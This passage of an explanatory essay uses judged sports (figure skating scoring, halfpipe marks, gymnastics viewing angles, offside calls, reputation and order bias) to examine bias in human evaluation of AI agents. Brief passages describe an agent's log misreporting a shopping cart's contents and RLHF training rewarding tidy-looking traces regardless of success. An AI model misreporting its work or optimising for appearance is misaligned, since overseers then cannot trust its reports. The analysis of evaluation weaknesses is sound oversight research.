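# What judged sports reveal about viewpoint and reputation bias in human evaluation of AI agents

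## How do judging panels score athletes, and how do people evaluate AI agents?

In a judged sport, the result depends on what officials think of a performance. Figure skating, gymnastics, diving, and halfpipe skiing and snowboarding all work this way. Ski jumping does in part, because its scores add style marks to a measured distance. Each judge on a trained panel marks the performance, and a formula combines the marks into a score. Federations usually publish each judge's marks, and many judges score the same athletes season after season, so economists and statisticians have an unusually good record of how expert evaluators go wrong.

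People who evaluate AI agents have a similar job. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as browsing the web, running code or moving a robot. The evaluator decides whether it did the task well, often from only a recording, a log or a final answer, and often knowing which company built it. A skating judge likewise watches from one place and knows who is skating. But the evaluator may have neither the rulebook nor the years of training that a skating judge has.

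### One skating score from start to finish

On 19 February 2026, the American skater Alysa Liu earned the highest score in the women's free skate at the Milan Winter Olympics, 150.20 points. *Judges Details per Skater* (2026), the International Skating Union's official marks sheet, gives the marks needed to recalculate her score.

According to the ISU's *Figure Skating Rules*, a technical panel of one controller and two specialists, all from different countries, first identifies each jump, spin and step sequence with the help of slow-motion replay. The panel settles disagreements by majority and gives no marks for quality. Each element has a base value in a published table, so identifying the element fixes its value for difficulty. The panel also flags doubtful points for the judges. *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?* (Zitzewitz, 2012) gives the example of a takeoff that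 may have come from the wrong edge of the blade. Liu's opening triple flip had such a flag, and the nine judges differed over how much it mattered, giving grades from 1 to 3.

Her triple loop, a jump with three rotations, is a simpler case, with a base value of 4.90. Each judge gave it a grade of execution, a whole number from −5 to +5 for how well she did it. The nine grades were 3, 3, 3, 3, 2, 3, 4, 3 and 3. The scoring system drops one highest and one lowest grade and averages the rest, which is called a trimmed mean. The seven remaining grades were all 3s, so the average was 3. For a single jump, each point of that average adds a tenth of the base value, so the grades added 1.47 points and the jump earned 6.37.

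Liu's twelve elements came to 77.74 points, of which 62.94 were base value and 14.80 came from the judges' grades. The judges also marked the whole program for composition, presentation and skating skills, on a scale that runs up to 10 in quarter-point steps. After trimming, those three marks were 8.96, 9.32 and 8.86. Their sum, 27.14, was multiplied by 2.67 to give the components roughly the same weight as the elements, which made 72.46 points. A fall would have meant a one-point deduction, but Liu did not fall, so the score was the sum of the two totals, 150.20.

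Judges' opinions therefore supplied 87.26 of the points, or 58%, and the table of difficulty supplied the rest. The division mattered that night. Kaori Sakamoto of Japan, second in the free skate with 147.67, got more from the judges than Liu did: 1.88 points more in grades of execution and 2.38 more in components. Liu finished ahead because her elements carried 6.79 points more in base value. (The scale for the 2026–27 season has slightly different base values and some new choreographic elements, but as Slater, in *ISU 2026-27 Scale of Values in Figure Skating*, explains, the framework is the same.)

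### One mark for a whole halfpipe run

In freeski halfpipe, skiers perform tricks while crossing from wall to wall of a long snow trench. Each judge gives the run one whole number from 0 to 100, without a table of difficulty. The international ski federation's *Snowboard & Freeski Park & Pipe Judges Handbook* (FIS, 2023) lists five criteria for that number: execution, difficulty, amplitude, variety and progression (novelty). All five count equally, but each judge weighs them privately, so no one else can see how they were combined.

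At the same Olympics, Eileen Gu of China won the women's event with her third run. Only a skier's best run counts, and six judges marked hers 95, 95, 94, 94, 95 and 96. Without the highest mark and one of the two lowest, the average is 94.75, the score in FIS's *Results Summary* (2026).

Halfpipe marks also differ from skating marks because halfpipe judges are supposed to compare runs, while skating judges are supposed to rate each skater against written criteria without comparing skaters. Under the FIS handbook, the first five to ten scores of the day become "anchor" scores, and judges place each later run above or below the runs already marked. The federation argues that a fixed points table would hold back a sport in which athletes keep inventing tricks. That seems fair, but without such a table, a judge's beliefs about a skier can affect the score in more ways. If a Milan judge had overrated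 Liu, her base value would have stayed the same, whereas a halfpipe judge who overrates a skier can also overrate the difficulty of the run.

### Three ways to evaluate an AI agent

Most human evaluation of AI agents looks more like halfpipe than skating: one overall verdict, with the reasons left inside the evaluator.

Sometimes the evaluator sees two attempts at the same task and picks the better one. This is quick, and people don't have to decide what a 7 out of 10 means. Sometimes the evaluator sees only the final answer and rates it. That works well if the answer is easy to check, but badly if checking it means redoing the task. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) includes a task in which an agent had to work out how much a family of four would save at the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets for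 four visits. The answer is a single sum of money, which doesn't show whether the agent used the right ticket price for a two-year-old.

The remaining option is to read the trace, the record of the agent's steps. In Magentic-UI, the Microsoft system in that study, the trace consists of a plan, a text description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots of the browser. A trace gives the evaluator far more information than an answer does, but it is still a view of the performance and can differ from what happened. One participant asked the agent to put a pizza, garlic puffs and fries in an online shopping cart. The participant believed the log, which listed three added items, but the cart held only two.

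Skating judges know what they are looking for. In contrast, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues observed that people's idea of a correct result from an AI agent was often subjective and shifted while the agent worked.

These verdicts can also outlive the occasion. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is a method of training an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. In the usual version, people compare pairs of attempts, and developers use the choices to train a second model, the reward model, which assigns each attempt a number. The numbers have to predict the choices. If attempt A has reward $r_A$ and attempt B has reward $r_B$, the standard formula for the chance that a person prefers A is

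$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

With rewards of 2 and 1, the formula gives A a 73% chance of being preferred. The developers then adjust the original system to produce behaviour with higher predicted reward. An unfair Olympic mark can deprive a skater of a medal, but it doesn't directly change how the next skater performs. In RLHF, if raters regularly prefer traces that look tidy, training makes the system produce more of them, whether or not the task gets done.

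### Measuring bias without the true score

Nobody knows the true score of a free skate, so it is hard to measure a judge's error. Gymnastics comes closest to having one, because its federation derives control scores from outside panels and video review after competitions. But *Judging the Judges* (2018), a statistical study of gymnastics judges, points out that the reviewers may be biased too, for instance if they know the panel's marks. The study uses the median mark to estimate true quality, and adds the marks of reviewers and reference judges to the panel's where they exist. A companion paper on a range of sports, also called *Judging the Judges* (2018), uses only the panel's marks and takes their median because one outlying mark shifts a median less than an average. The difference between a judge's mark and the median is then used to estimate that judge's error.

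The reasoning behind this is called within-performance comparison. All the judges on a panel watched the same skate, so its quality cancels out when a researcher subtracts one judge's mark from another's, and any remaining difference must come from the judges.

A high mark need not be favouritism, because some judges are generous in general. In Milan, the judge listed ninth gave composition marks above the panel's trimmed score to 15 of the top 18 skaters, and the average gap over all 18 was about 0.19 points. For Lee Haein of South Korea the gap was 0.54. Subtracting the judge's usual generosity leaves about 0.35, and a single remaining gap of that size is not evidence of favouritism when marks move in steps of 0.25. The remaining gaps are evidence only if they form a pattern over many performances, such as being larger when judge and athlete share a nationality. *Trimming of extreme votes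 and favoritism* (Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski, 2026) uses 29,383 marks from 55 judges on 5,305 freeski halfpipe runs, and its statistical model accounts for both the quality of each run and the habits of each judge.

Judges may agree closely about performances at one level of quality and less closely at another, so a gap that is ordinary at one level can be striking at the other. Both papers called *Judging the Judges* therefore treat the normal spread of marks as varying with the quality of the performance.

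### What the comparison cannot find

A simple equation helps to keep the sources of error apart. It is a bookkeeping device and not a finding from any of these studies:

**mark = true quality + error shared through the view + error shared through reputation + the judge's own bias + noise**

In an invented example, a halfpipe run deserves a score of 80. All five judges sit in one booth, from which none can see the skier's hand drag on the snow, so each scores the run 4 points too high. Because the skier is the reigning champion, the judges expect a good run, and each unintentionally adds another 3 points. Judge A comes from the skier's country and adds 3 more, while Judge E is stricter than the others and takes off 2. Noise is the variation that would appear if the same judge scored the same run again.

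| Judge | True quality | Shared: view | Shared: reputation | Own bias | Noise | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | +4 | +3 | +3 | 0 | 90 |
| B | 80 | +4 | +3 | 0 | +1 | 88 |
| C | 80 | +4 | +3 | 0 | −1 | 86 |
| D | 80 | +4 | +3 | 0 | 0 | 87 |
| E | 80 | +4 | +3 | −2 | 0 | 85 |

Comparing the marks with the median of 87 correctly shows that Judge A is 3 points high and Judge E is 2 points low. With enough runs, a researcher could distinguish these biases from noise and find that A's depends on the skier's nationality and E's does not. But the median is 7 points too high, and the researcher could not detect that from the five marks. Judges who had a full view and had never heard of the skier could give the same marks to a run that deserved 87. Adding judges to the same booth would make people more confident in 87 without correcting the error.

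Agreement among judges is weak evidence of accuracy. Krumer and colleagues report that judges' marks for the same freeski run differ by an average of 2.40 points on a 100-point scale. That is close agreement, but the marks could still all be too high or too low.

The same arithmetic applies to people rating AI agents. Ten people who read only the log of the pizza order could all agree that the cart held three items, whether or not it did. Asking people to compare two attempts removes errors that affect both scores equally, but not errors that affect only one. If attempt A deserves 60, attempt B deserves 70, and the rater gives both 5 points too many, B still wins. But if A's log also omits a failed step that should lower its score by 15 points, A gets 80 and B gets 75. Every rater with that log has the same reason to choose A wrongly, and under RLHF that choice becomes training data.

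Collusion creates a similar problem, because it shifts several judges' scores in the same direction. Suppose that on a panel of nine, a skater's compatriot adds 3 points and the other eight judges add 1 point each as part of a bargain. The plain average rises by 11 points divided by 9, or about 1.2. A within-performance comparison shows the compatriot only 2 points above the rest, which suggests a gain of 2 divided by 9, or about 0.2. Zitzewitz criticises earlier skating research for subtracting the other judges' favours when it should have added them.

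Zitzewitz compared the same skater across competitions, with and without a compatriot on the panel, while allowing for how generous the marking was in each round. This method can detect favours from the whole panel, but it adds the assumption that skaters do not perform better when a compatriot is judging. That assumption could fail if, for example, host countries pick more of their own judges and skaters do better at home, so Zitzewitz also adjusted for events in the skater's home country and region. Detecting other errors that evaluators share likewise requires something to differ between evaluators or occasions, such as what the evaluators know about the performer or where they sit.

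## Does where a judge sits change the score?

One way to detect errors caused by the viewing angle is to show judges the same performance from two places. Takaoka and Watanabe (1997) did this in *The Validity of Artistic Gymnastics Judging*, using videotape of parallel bars routines from the 1993 All Japan championships, shot from the side of the bars and from a diagonal. They sorted the routines into fifteen levels by final score, picked one at random from each level, and asked 36 certified judges to mark all fifteen from both positions.

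Where the judges sat changed their execution deductions, and so their scores. It had no significant effect on the start value, which is what a routine is worth before deductions for faults. This is probably because a judge can recognise most skills from almost anywhere, but needs a good angle to notice a slightly bent knee.

Position also mattered for a much simpler skill. In a 1977 experiment, 24 women marked 40 college students on a squat vault. Some judges had only written training and others had extensive training, and each group was split between the side and the front of the vaulting box. The extensively trained judges at the front gave significantly lower marks, perhaps because training had taught them to spot faults that show best from there. Neither experiment had a true score to compare with, so we can't tell which position gives more accurate marks.

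### Why experts only partly correct for a bad angle

The cross on rings is easier to check, because the main fault is an angle. The gymnast hangs between two rings with both arms stretched out sideways, and the arms should be horizontal. From directly in front, a judge sees the true angle of the arms. From further round, the arms look shorter from side to side while the height difference between hand and shoulder stays the same, so the slope looks steeper. For a distant viewer at the same height as the gymnast, the relation is

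$$\tan(\text{apparent angle}) = \frac{\tan(\text{true angle})}{\cos(\text{viewing angle})}$$

An arm held 10° off horizontal looks 10° off to a judge directly in front, 14° off to a judge 45° to the side, and 19° off to a judge 60° to the side. At 90°, the nearer arm points straight at the judge, who can estimate its angle only from the heights of the hand and shoulder.

A round plate on a table casts an oval image in the eye, yet it looks round. Psychologists call the ability to perceive an object's real shape despite its slant "shape constancy." Massaro cites several investigators who found that it declines as an object rotates away from facing the viewer. Todd and Norman had people adjust the shapes of real and virtual objects using cues that included motion and depth from both eyes. They found large constant errors, meaning errors in a consistent direction, and large differences between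 observers, so the error from a bad angle is partly shared and partly individual.

Plessner and Schallies (2005), in *Judging the cross on rings*, tested whether expertise removes the effect of viewpoint. They showed photographs of crosses to 40 gymnastics judges and 40 laypeople, who estimated how many degrees the arms were from horizontal. Cameras in different places photographed each cross at the same moment, so only the viewpoint differed. Half the participants also had to judge how long each picture stayed on the screen, which took up some of their attention.

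The judges did much better than the laypeople, and the extra task affected only the laypeople. This suggests a trained judge's estimate takes little deliberate effort. But the judges' errors still increased as the viewpoint moved away from the front.

Geometry is a likely reason, although the experiment didn't test it. To correct for a slanted view, a judge has to know the viewing angle. An arm that looks 19° off horizontal could be 10° off and seen from 60°, or 14° off and seen from 45°. A judge who misjudges the gymnast's orientation by that 15° will be wrong about the arm by 4°, however many crosses they have seen. A judge in an arena keeps the same seat and may learn to correct for it, which the mixed photographs didn't allow, though the gymnast may not face exactly the same way each time.

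The best seat for a judge probably depends on the skill and on the fault the judge is looking for. In *Influence of angle of view on judges' evaluations of inverted cross*, Dallas, Mavidis and Chairopoulou (2011) showed 16 Greek judges photographs of eight gymnasts holding an upside-down version of the cross. The judges saw the photographs from 0°, 45° and 90°, three times each and in random order. Their precision, or how closely their repeated estimates agreed, was best at 45° and for arms between 16° and 30° off horizontal. Their accuracy, or how close the estimates came to the truth, depended on the viewing angle, the size of the gymnast's fault and the combination of the two. A literature review in *Reliability of judging in Olympic breaking at the 2024 Paris games* gives the front as the most reliable view in gymnastics, but the inverted cross seems to be an exception.

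### Football offside, where there is a right answer

Researchers can study how an official's position affects offside calls in football because they can later measure from video where everyone was. An attacker is offside if they are closer to the goal than the last defender, not counting the goalkeeper, when a teammate passes the ball. An assistant referee makes the call from the touchline.

*Errors in judging 'offside' in football* (Oudejans, Verheijen and colleagues, 2000) reports that assistant referees often stand beyond the last defender, where errors are "optically inevitable". Suppose an assistant is 1 metre too close to the goal line, the defender is 20 metres from the touchline and the attacker is 30 metres from it. When the assistant's line of sight past the defender reaches the attacker, it is half a metre further from the goal than the defender is, so an attacker who is 30 centimetres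 onside will look offside. If the attacker is only 10 metres from the touchline, an attacker who is 30 centimetres offside will look onside. Concentrating harder doesn't help, because the assistant is correctly reporting how the players look from that spot.

The evidence from matches is less clear. Mallo, Gonzalez Frutos and colleagues, in *Effect of positioning on the accuracy of decision making*, measured 165 close offside situations at the 2009 Confederations Cup, of which the assistant referees got 21 (12.7%) wrong. Their distance from the offside line made no difference, averaging 0.79 metres for correct decisions and 0.67 for incorrect ones. The angle between the ball and the relevant player, as seen by the assistant, did matter. Errors were least common at 46–60° and most common above 75°, though 21 errors are few to divide among six bands of angle.

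This is only a weak argument against the optical explanation. In the example above, the size and direction of the error depend on how far away both players are, so averaging the assistant's distance from the line could easily hide the effect. Good positioning does reduce the error. In the German league calls in *Evaluating erroneous offside calls in soccer*, no assistant was more than a metre out of line, and the average was 0.79 metres. At that average distance, the half-metre error in the example would shrink to 40 centimetres.

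Some of the mistakes may have nothing to do with where the assistant stands. *Match Analysis of Soccer Refereeing Using Spatiotemporal Data* describes the main rival explanation, the flash-lag effect, in which a moving object seems to be further along than it is, so a running attacker would look offside too early. In an analysis of 337 decisions at the 2002 World Cup, 86.6% of the errors were wrongly raised flags, which supports this explanation. However, Mallo and colleagues found 11 wrongly raised flags and 10 wrongly withheld ones, which is hard to explain by flash-lag alone. Moving the assistant could correct an optical error, but not an illusion that occurs wherever the assistant stands.

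The side of the field can matter too, even when the observer has a clear view. *Directionality in Aesthetic Judgments and Performance Evaluation* describes an experiment in which 72 people who read from left to right rated goals as stronger, faster and more beautiful when the play moved from left to right. People who read from right to left showed the opposite preference. Spectators on opposite sides of a pitch see the same goal move in opposite directions, so judges who all sit on one side would share any resulting bias.

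### The missed grab in Beijing

On 7 February 2022, the Canadian snowboarder Max Parrot won the Olympic final in slopestyle, in which riders perform tricks on a course of rails and jumps. Riders are supposed to grab the board in mid-air on jumps, but on the first jump of his winning run, Parrot seems to have grabbed his knee instead. Associated Press (2022) compared a missed grab to an extra step or a fall in a gymnastics floor routine.

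In the Whitelines interview *All Rise*, head judge Iztok Sumatic explained what happened. Five of the nine scoring judges scored the trick, two for that part of the course and three for overall impression. Sumatic was watching as well. They all had the same camera feed, on which the grab looked clean, and they had seconds to decide. The judges could ask for a replay if they thought something had gone wrong, but nobody thought so. By the time they saw the trick from another angle, the score was in and they couldn't change it.

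Parrot beat his teammate Mark McMorris by 2.43 points and Su Yiming of China by 2.26. According to the Associated Press, a deduction for the grab would easily have erased either margin. Sumatic agreed that the scores would have been different but thought the rest of the run was exceptional, so it isn't certain who would have won.

Sumatic had an obvious interest in defending the panel, but the explanation is plausible because coaches who had watched the same feed told the judges that they too had thought the run was superb. When several experienced people make the same obvious mistake, the cause may be what they were shown. Dropping the highest and lowest marks couldn't have helped, because every mark for that trick depended on the same feed.

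Any rule that provides a second look on request has a serious weakness, because judges may not know they need one. A judge whose view is blocked knows that something is missing, but Parrot's judges had no sign of this, and neither did the people who rated a robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object.

Suppose riders miss a grab in 10 runs out of 100, and the main camera makes seven of the misses look doubtful and three look clean. Judges who ask for a replay whenever they have doubts can settle the seven, but they won't detect the other three. If officials also checked a random fifth of the clean-looking runs from another angle that showed the grab clearly, they would catch only 0.6 of the three on average, but over a season the federation could use the results to estimate how often the main camera makes a miss look clean. To catch all three, the judges need to see every run from such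 an angle before the score becomes final.

The same reasoning should apply to someone who opens an AI agent's full log only when the final answer looks wrong, but we can't tell from the Beijing case how often this approach fails.

### More cameras and more replays

An automatic second angle would probably have been enough in Beijing. The main cost is time, since broadcasters want a score quickly.

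Judges could also sit in different places. A misleading angle would then cause disagreement, which people can notice and investigate. But the usual ways of handling marks treat disagreement as a fault. If four judges see a clean grab and the fifth sees a hand on a knee, a trimmed mean may discard the only correct mark. A review that compares each judge with the panel's median would then count that mark against the judge who was right. Takaoka and Watanabe concluded that judges' scores need not all be the same, which seems right when judges watch from different angles. But the judge with the better view also needs a way to stop the scoring and show the others what they missed.

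Some sports rely on appeals for a second look at a score. Allen, Fenton and Parry explain in *Computerised Gymnastics Judging Scoring System Implementation* that gymnasts and coaches can appeal the difficulty score but not the execution score. At the 2012 Olympics, a successful appeal moved Japan's men from fourth to second and pushed Ukraine out of the medals. But gymnasts have no reason to appeal when judges credit them with a skill they didn't complete, so appeals correct only the marks that are too low.

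Replay can also miss things. Ishikawa, Yasu and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the approval of jumping techniques on the balance beam*, point out that gymnastics replay usually comes from a fixed side camera, which can leave parts of the body out of sight. An article in The Conversation on offside decisions notes that match video often has 30 frames per second and that fast players can still be blurred. At that rate, a player running at 8 metres per second covers 27 centimetres between frames, which could change the decision if the pass happens between them.

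### Measuring the body by computer

A more ambitious remedy is to measure the performance. In a trial for USA Gymnastics, *Judging gymnastics with biomechanics* (1999) combined computer measurements of 25 gymnasts' vaults with a human judge's mark for form. The measurements separated the gymnasts more clearly than before, which is useful, although a wider spread of scores isn't necessarily more accurate.

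The leading system today is Fujitsu's Judging Support System. Several synchronised cameras film the gymnast, and software identifies skills from the estimated 3D positions of the joints. In principle this removes the problem with the cross on rings, because the software can calculate an arm's angle without a camera directly in front. The system officially debuted at the 2019 world championships and now covers every apparatus. According to *Fujitsu Judging Support System* (2023), each apparatus had four cameras, except floor, which had eight. At that time officials used the system only for appeals and only for difficulty, so its use was as one-sided as other appeals.

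Ishikawa and colleagues compared the system with five certified judges on a particularly hard call, the switch leap to ring position on the balance beam. The gymnast must leap into a split of at least 170°, arch backwards and raise the rear foot at least as high as the top of the head. If the ring shape doesn't count, the leap drops from difficulty level E to C. Four college gymnasts did 110 of these leaps, and a coach with a judging qualification picked out 46 borderline ones. The judges saw each leap once, at normal speed.

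The judges agreed only moderately with one another. Their Fleiss' kappa, a measure on which 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement, was 0.44. Taking the majority of the five as the panel's decision, the published counts work out like this:

| | Panel credited the leap | Panel rejected the leap |
|---|---|---|
| System credited the leap | 15 | 9 |
| System rejected the leap | 2 | 20 |

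The system and the panel agreed on 35 of the 46 leaps. The system credited 24 and the panel credited 17. They would presumably agree more often on ordinary leaps. Nobody had an independent true answer, so there is no way to tell whether the system or the panel was wrong on the 11 leaps where they disagreed.

Two of the leaps show how hard it can be to check the system. In one, the split was 187° and the rear foot was 3 centimetres below the top of the head. All five judges credited it, but the system didn't. The system did credit a leap that all five judges rejected, with a split of 176° and a foot 4 centimetres too low. This second leap was worse on both of the measurements that have explicit thresholds. There may be a good reason for the system's decisions, such as the slightly larger arch in the second leap, but Fujitsu's decision rules are proprietary. The system also works at 30 frames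 per second, so it can miss the instant when the body is most extended.

The international gymnastics federation (FIG) stresses in its guide to the system that a computer doesn't get tired and applies the same standard from morning until late at night. That is an advantage at the world championships, where one judge told Allen and colleagues that a day can run from six in the morning to ten at night. But a consistent system will also repeat its mistakes all day, for every gymnast whose body position triggers them.

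The software's limits caused concern at the October 2026 world championships in Rotterdam. McCharles (2026), in *Worlds 2026 Rotterdam Fujitsu Judging Support System Webinar Summary*, supports the project but notes that the software can't analyse curved lines of the body. McCharles, a gymnastics coach, also suspected that it had led to harsher decisions on straight and folded body positions, including some that judges had accepted only weeks earlier, and called this unfair. McCharles assumed this rather than measured it, and the software was more lenient than the judges on the ring leaps. Still, the complaint is fair even if the new decisions were more accurate, because gymnasts had built their routines around the old standard. *A Cautionary Look at the Fujitsu Judging Support System* (2026) reports that Hardy Fink, a veteran judging expert, was also worried and sent the federation a list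 of concerns and suggested improvements.

The federation, which now calls itself World Gymnastics, wants to go further. Its president, Morinari Watanabe, hopes to have AI judging at the 2028 Olympics to reduce scoring errors, according to Life.ru's *Международная федерация гимнастики хочет заменить судей на ИИ* (2026). He has also said he dreams of having no human judges at all. The coaching blog post *Watanabe* (2026) makes a more modest proposal, that computers measure height, distance, alignment and angles while people judge artistry. Most of the nine people Allen and colleagues interviewed doubted that the system could judge artistry. For now, FIG's *Appendix to the Code of Points 2025-2028* provides only for "restricted use" of scoring assistance during competitions.

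Figure skating is at an earlier stage. Swiss Timing's Smart Vision system already produces data about skaters' performances, but after its June congress the ISU (2026) called help with officiating a long-term objective.

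## Do judges give higher marks to athletes with a reputation?

Reputation bias occurs when a judge's existing beliefs about an athlete change the mark. To detect it, researchers show the same performance to judges who believe different things about the athlete, whereas the experiments on viewing angle changed what judges could see.

In *The name game*, Findlay (2001) had judges mark the short programs of 14 female figure skaters. Some judges knew the skater they were marking and others didn't. Under the scoring system of the time, each judge gave marks for technical merit and artistic impression, which together determined that judge's ranking of the skaters. Findlay also asked the judges to give a technical base mark, list the elements they had seen and state the deductions they would make for errors.

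Skaters placed higher with judges who knew them. The difference was 2.43 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, though we can't convert it into a number of places. Those judges also gave them higher marks of all three kinds, but neither deductions nor the judges' accuracy in identifying elements differed significantly. Reputation seems to have affected how good the judges thought a program was, but not what they thought the skater had done.

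With only 14 skaters, Findlay could easily have missed a small effect on deductions. Judges may also know skaters because they come from the same region, so some of the extra marks could reflect local loyalty. But if the pattern is right, a technical panel only partly solves the problem. A published table now serves roughly the same purpose as the base mark, but more than half of Liu's score in Milan still came from judges' opinions.

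Football referees have shown a similar pattern. *The Moral Gatekeeper* describes an experiment in which 38 referees watched clips of a team in blue, and one group read beforehand that the team was aggressive. The two groups called similar numbers of fouls, but the warned group gave more yellow and red cards.

Reputation may affect whether officials think an action happened, as well as how they grade it, but the evidence is mixed. Baseball umpires mostly make yes-or-no calls, and *The Issue of Unconscious Bias in Referee Decisions* cites research by Kim and King in which high-status players got favourable calls they hadn't earned. In basketball, *Searching for Judgment Biases Among Elite Basketball Referees* found no significant star treatment in 250 plays. Referees called an offensive foul on 15.4% of plays in which the attacker was much better known than the defender, and on 19.9% of plays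 between players of similar standing. The first group included only 39 plays, so a modest bias could still exist.

### One earlier performance can be enough

Judges can form an expectation of an athlete without knowing the athlete's whole career. Ste-Marie (1989), in *Effects of Prior Processing on Judging Gymnastics*, filmed gymnasts doing the same moves twice, once perfectly and once with a single error of form. Twenty-four judges watched a series of short clips and reported any errors. About two minutes later they judged a second series, in which some clips repeated ones from the first, some showed the other version of a move from the first, and some showed new moves.

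The judges were right about 78.7% of the identical clips, 75.4% of the new moves and 72.1% of the moves that had changed. Only the gap between the identical and the changed clips was statistically significant. So judges with a misleading memory judged less accurately than those with an accurate one, but this experiment doesn't establish that a misleading memory is worse than none.

The earlier clips influenced experienced and novice judges to a similar extent. Half of the judges had judged for more than ten years and half for three years or less. The experienced judges did notice more of the errors in the second series, 73.4% compared with 59.4% for the novices.

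Ste-Marie then warned 15 other judges about the effect before they started. Their accuracy followed the same order, but the differences were no longer significant. It's hard to know whether the warning caused this, because there were fewer judges and they also had to say whether they had seen each clip before. The judges were no more accurate when they recognised that a move had changed than when they didn't. That suggests awareness does little to prevent the effect, but the evidence is weak because the experiment found no significant effect overall.

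Ste-Marie told Tran (2004, *Why Gymnastics Judges Will Never Get a Perfect "10"*) that the effect was still present when judges returned to the laboratory a week later, so a qualifying round could affect marks in a final. Unlike a champion's reputation, the effect can hurt an athlete as easily as help. Judges who saw an error in the warm-up may see one in competition that isn't there, and those who saw a clean warm-up may miss a real one.

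### Expecting the best gymnast last

Gymnastics coaches traditionally send out their weakest gymnast first and their best last. At a Nebraska high school meet in 1971, several coaches told the director of officials, John Scheer, that the scores kept going up. Scheer found that scores rose in all seven events and that the rise was statistically significant in three, according to Sports Illustrated's *A Gymnastics Critic Says the Later You Perform, the Better You Score* (1984). That alone proves little, since the later gymnasts may have been better.

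Scheer therefore took video of a 1973 college meet and made a second version in which the first and fourth gymnasts on selected teams swapped places. Twelve nationally certified judges marked both versions, 48 hours apart. The gymnasts got significantly higher marks when they appeared fourth than when they appeared first. Scheer and Charles Ansorge repeated the experiment with a women's meet from 1977, using ten judges and 40 gymnasts who each appeared both first and fifth. The gymnasts again got higher marks in the later position.

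*Expectation biases in gymnastics judging* (Plessner, 1999) reports the largest of these experiments, in which 48 judges marked routines from a men's team competition. It also found that routines placed fifth in the team order got higher marks than those placed first, though this depended on how difficult the routine was to judge. The advantage came partly from shortcuts in arriving at a mark and partly from how the judges perceived single elements. Findlay's skating judges, however, identified elements equally well whether or not the skater had a reputation. Both results may be right, because the sports and the sources of the expectation were different.

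The order effect has a rival explanation that doesn't involve expectations about the gymnast. Fasold (2015), in *A theory based intervention*, argues that judges avoid extreme marks early in a series because they haven't yet settled how to use the scale. A judge who gives the first gymnast a 9.9 has almost no room left for a better one. In *Extreme judgments depend on the expectation of following judgments*, 41 people judged the same single gymnastics performance. The 21 who expected to judge only one performance used the extreme categories more often than the 20 who expected a series.

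A weak routine performed first could distinguish the two explanations. Judges would mark it too low if they expect weak gymnasts to go first, but too high if they are avoiding extreme marks. Plessner's finding about single elements supports the expectation explanation, since saving room at the top of the scale shouldn't affect whether a judge notices a fault. Probably both contribute, and both would lower the mark of an excellent gymnast who goes first.

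Several experiments have found an effect of team order, but this doesn't show that everyone who competes late in the day has an advantage. *Revisiting difficulty bias, and other forms of bias, in elite level gymnastics* looked for that broader effect in competition scores and didn't find it.

### Do harder routines get credit twice?

Judges can also form an expectation during the performance. Difficulty bias occurs when judges give a harder programme higher marks for qualities that are supposed to be separate from difficulty.

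Gymnastics is a good place to look for this bias because it has separate scores for difficulty and execution. In data from the 2009 world championships, Morgan and Rotthoff found that gymnasts who attempted harder routines got higher execution scores than their performances warranted. *Revisiting difficulty bias, and other forms of bias, in elite level gymnastics* used newer data and found a large bias for women but none for men. This difference is puzzling if the cause is a general habit of human judgement.

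The evidence from skating is less convincing, although the figures look more dramatic. In *Technical and Program Component scores frozen together*, Cheng and Gonzalez analysed 208 competitions from the 2018–19 season. The technical score accounted for at least 88.9% of the variation in component scores in every discipline, which they interpret as difficulty bias.

But the data covered skaters from beginner to elite. Beginners attempt easier jumps and skate with less polish, so the two scores would rise together even if every judge were perfect. The technical score also includes the judges' own grades of execution, so a generous panel raises both. The relationship was strongest in ice dance, which has no jumps, and this seems more consistent with general skating ability than with judges being swayed by jumps. A better test would compare skaters of similar ability who attempted programs of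 different difficulty.

*Sources of Bias in One-Meter Diving Competitions*, by McGee, Downey and Berg, reports minimal bias by gender or age, but more by the difficulty of the dive. If judges do credit difficulty twice, athletes have a reason to attempt skills they can't yet do well.

### The case for using reputation

One could argue that judges are right to consider reputation. Champions usually perform well, so reputation is useful evidence when a judge has only a moment to see what happened.

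Suppose a gymnast's past form suggests a 9.0, and the judge sees what looks like an 8.0. Past form is uncertain because gymnasts have good and bad days, and the view is uncertain because judges miss things. If both kinds of error follow a bell curve and neither leans in a consistent direction, the best guess weights each number by one over the square of its standard deviation:

$$\text{best guess} = \frac{\text{past form}/s_p^2 + \text{view}/s_v^2}{1/s_p^2 + 1/s_v^2}$$

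Here $s_p$ and $s_v$ are the standard deviations for past form and for the view. If both are 0.5, the two numbers count equally and the best guess is 8.5. If a worse seat raises $s_v$ to 1.0, past form gets four times the weight of the view and the best guess is 8.8. So a poor view causes errors of angle and also gives a sensible judge more reason to rely on reputation.

None of the experiments above varied the view and the reputation together, but a tennis experiment comes fairly close. In *The role of time pressure and accountability*, people rated a player more highly if they had seen the player show confident body language in the warm-up, and the effect was stronger when they had to rate quickly. Having less time presumably made them less certain of what they saw.

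The defence is right that using past form makes the estimate more accurate. It cuts the typical error from 0.5 to about 0.35 with the good view, and from 1.0 to about 0.45 with the poor view. But a mark is supposed to reward today's routine. A newcomer whose past form suggests 7.0 and whose routine also looks like an 8.0 gets 7.5 from the judge with the good view and 7.2 from the judge with the poor one. The champion therefore wins by 1.0 points with the first judge and 1.6 with the second, although the two routines looked equally good to both judges.

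The defence also fails when there is a panel. Suppose nine judges with good views make independent errors, and on average they see an 8.0. Their average is much more reliable than one judge's view, so past form should count for very little, and the formula gives 8.1. But if each judge privately allows for the gymnast's reputation before marking, the average comes out at 8.5. This is a bad estimate even though each judge was reasonable, because the panel has counted the same reputation nine times.

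Reputation may affect marks in skating. Courty's *Are judges influenced by past outcomes?* compares skaters on either side of cut-offs in the starting order, which gives judges a rough or precise idea of how each skater did in the first stage. The judges relied on those earlier results when marking the second stage, despite explicit instructions not to. This made the rankings both biased and inefficient, particularly when the starting order gave only a rough idea. In diving, *Measuring Sources of Bias in Diving Competitions* (2023) lists reputation bias among those the sport's international federation warns against, along with difficulty bias and conformity between judges.

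### Why trust is dangerous when faults are rare

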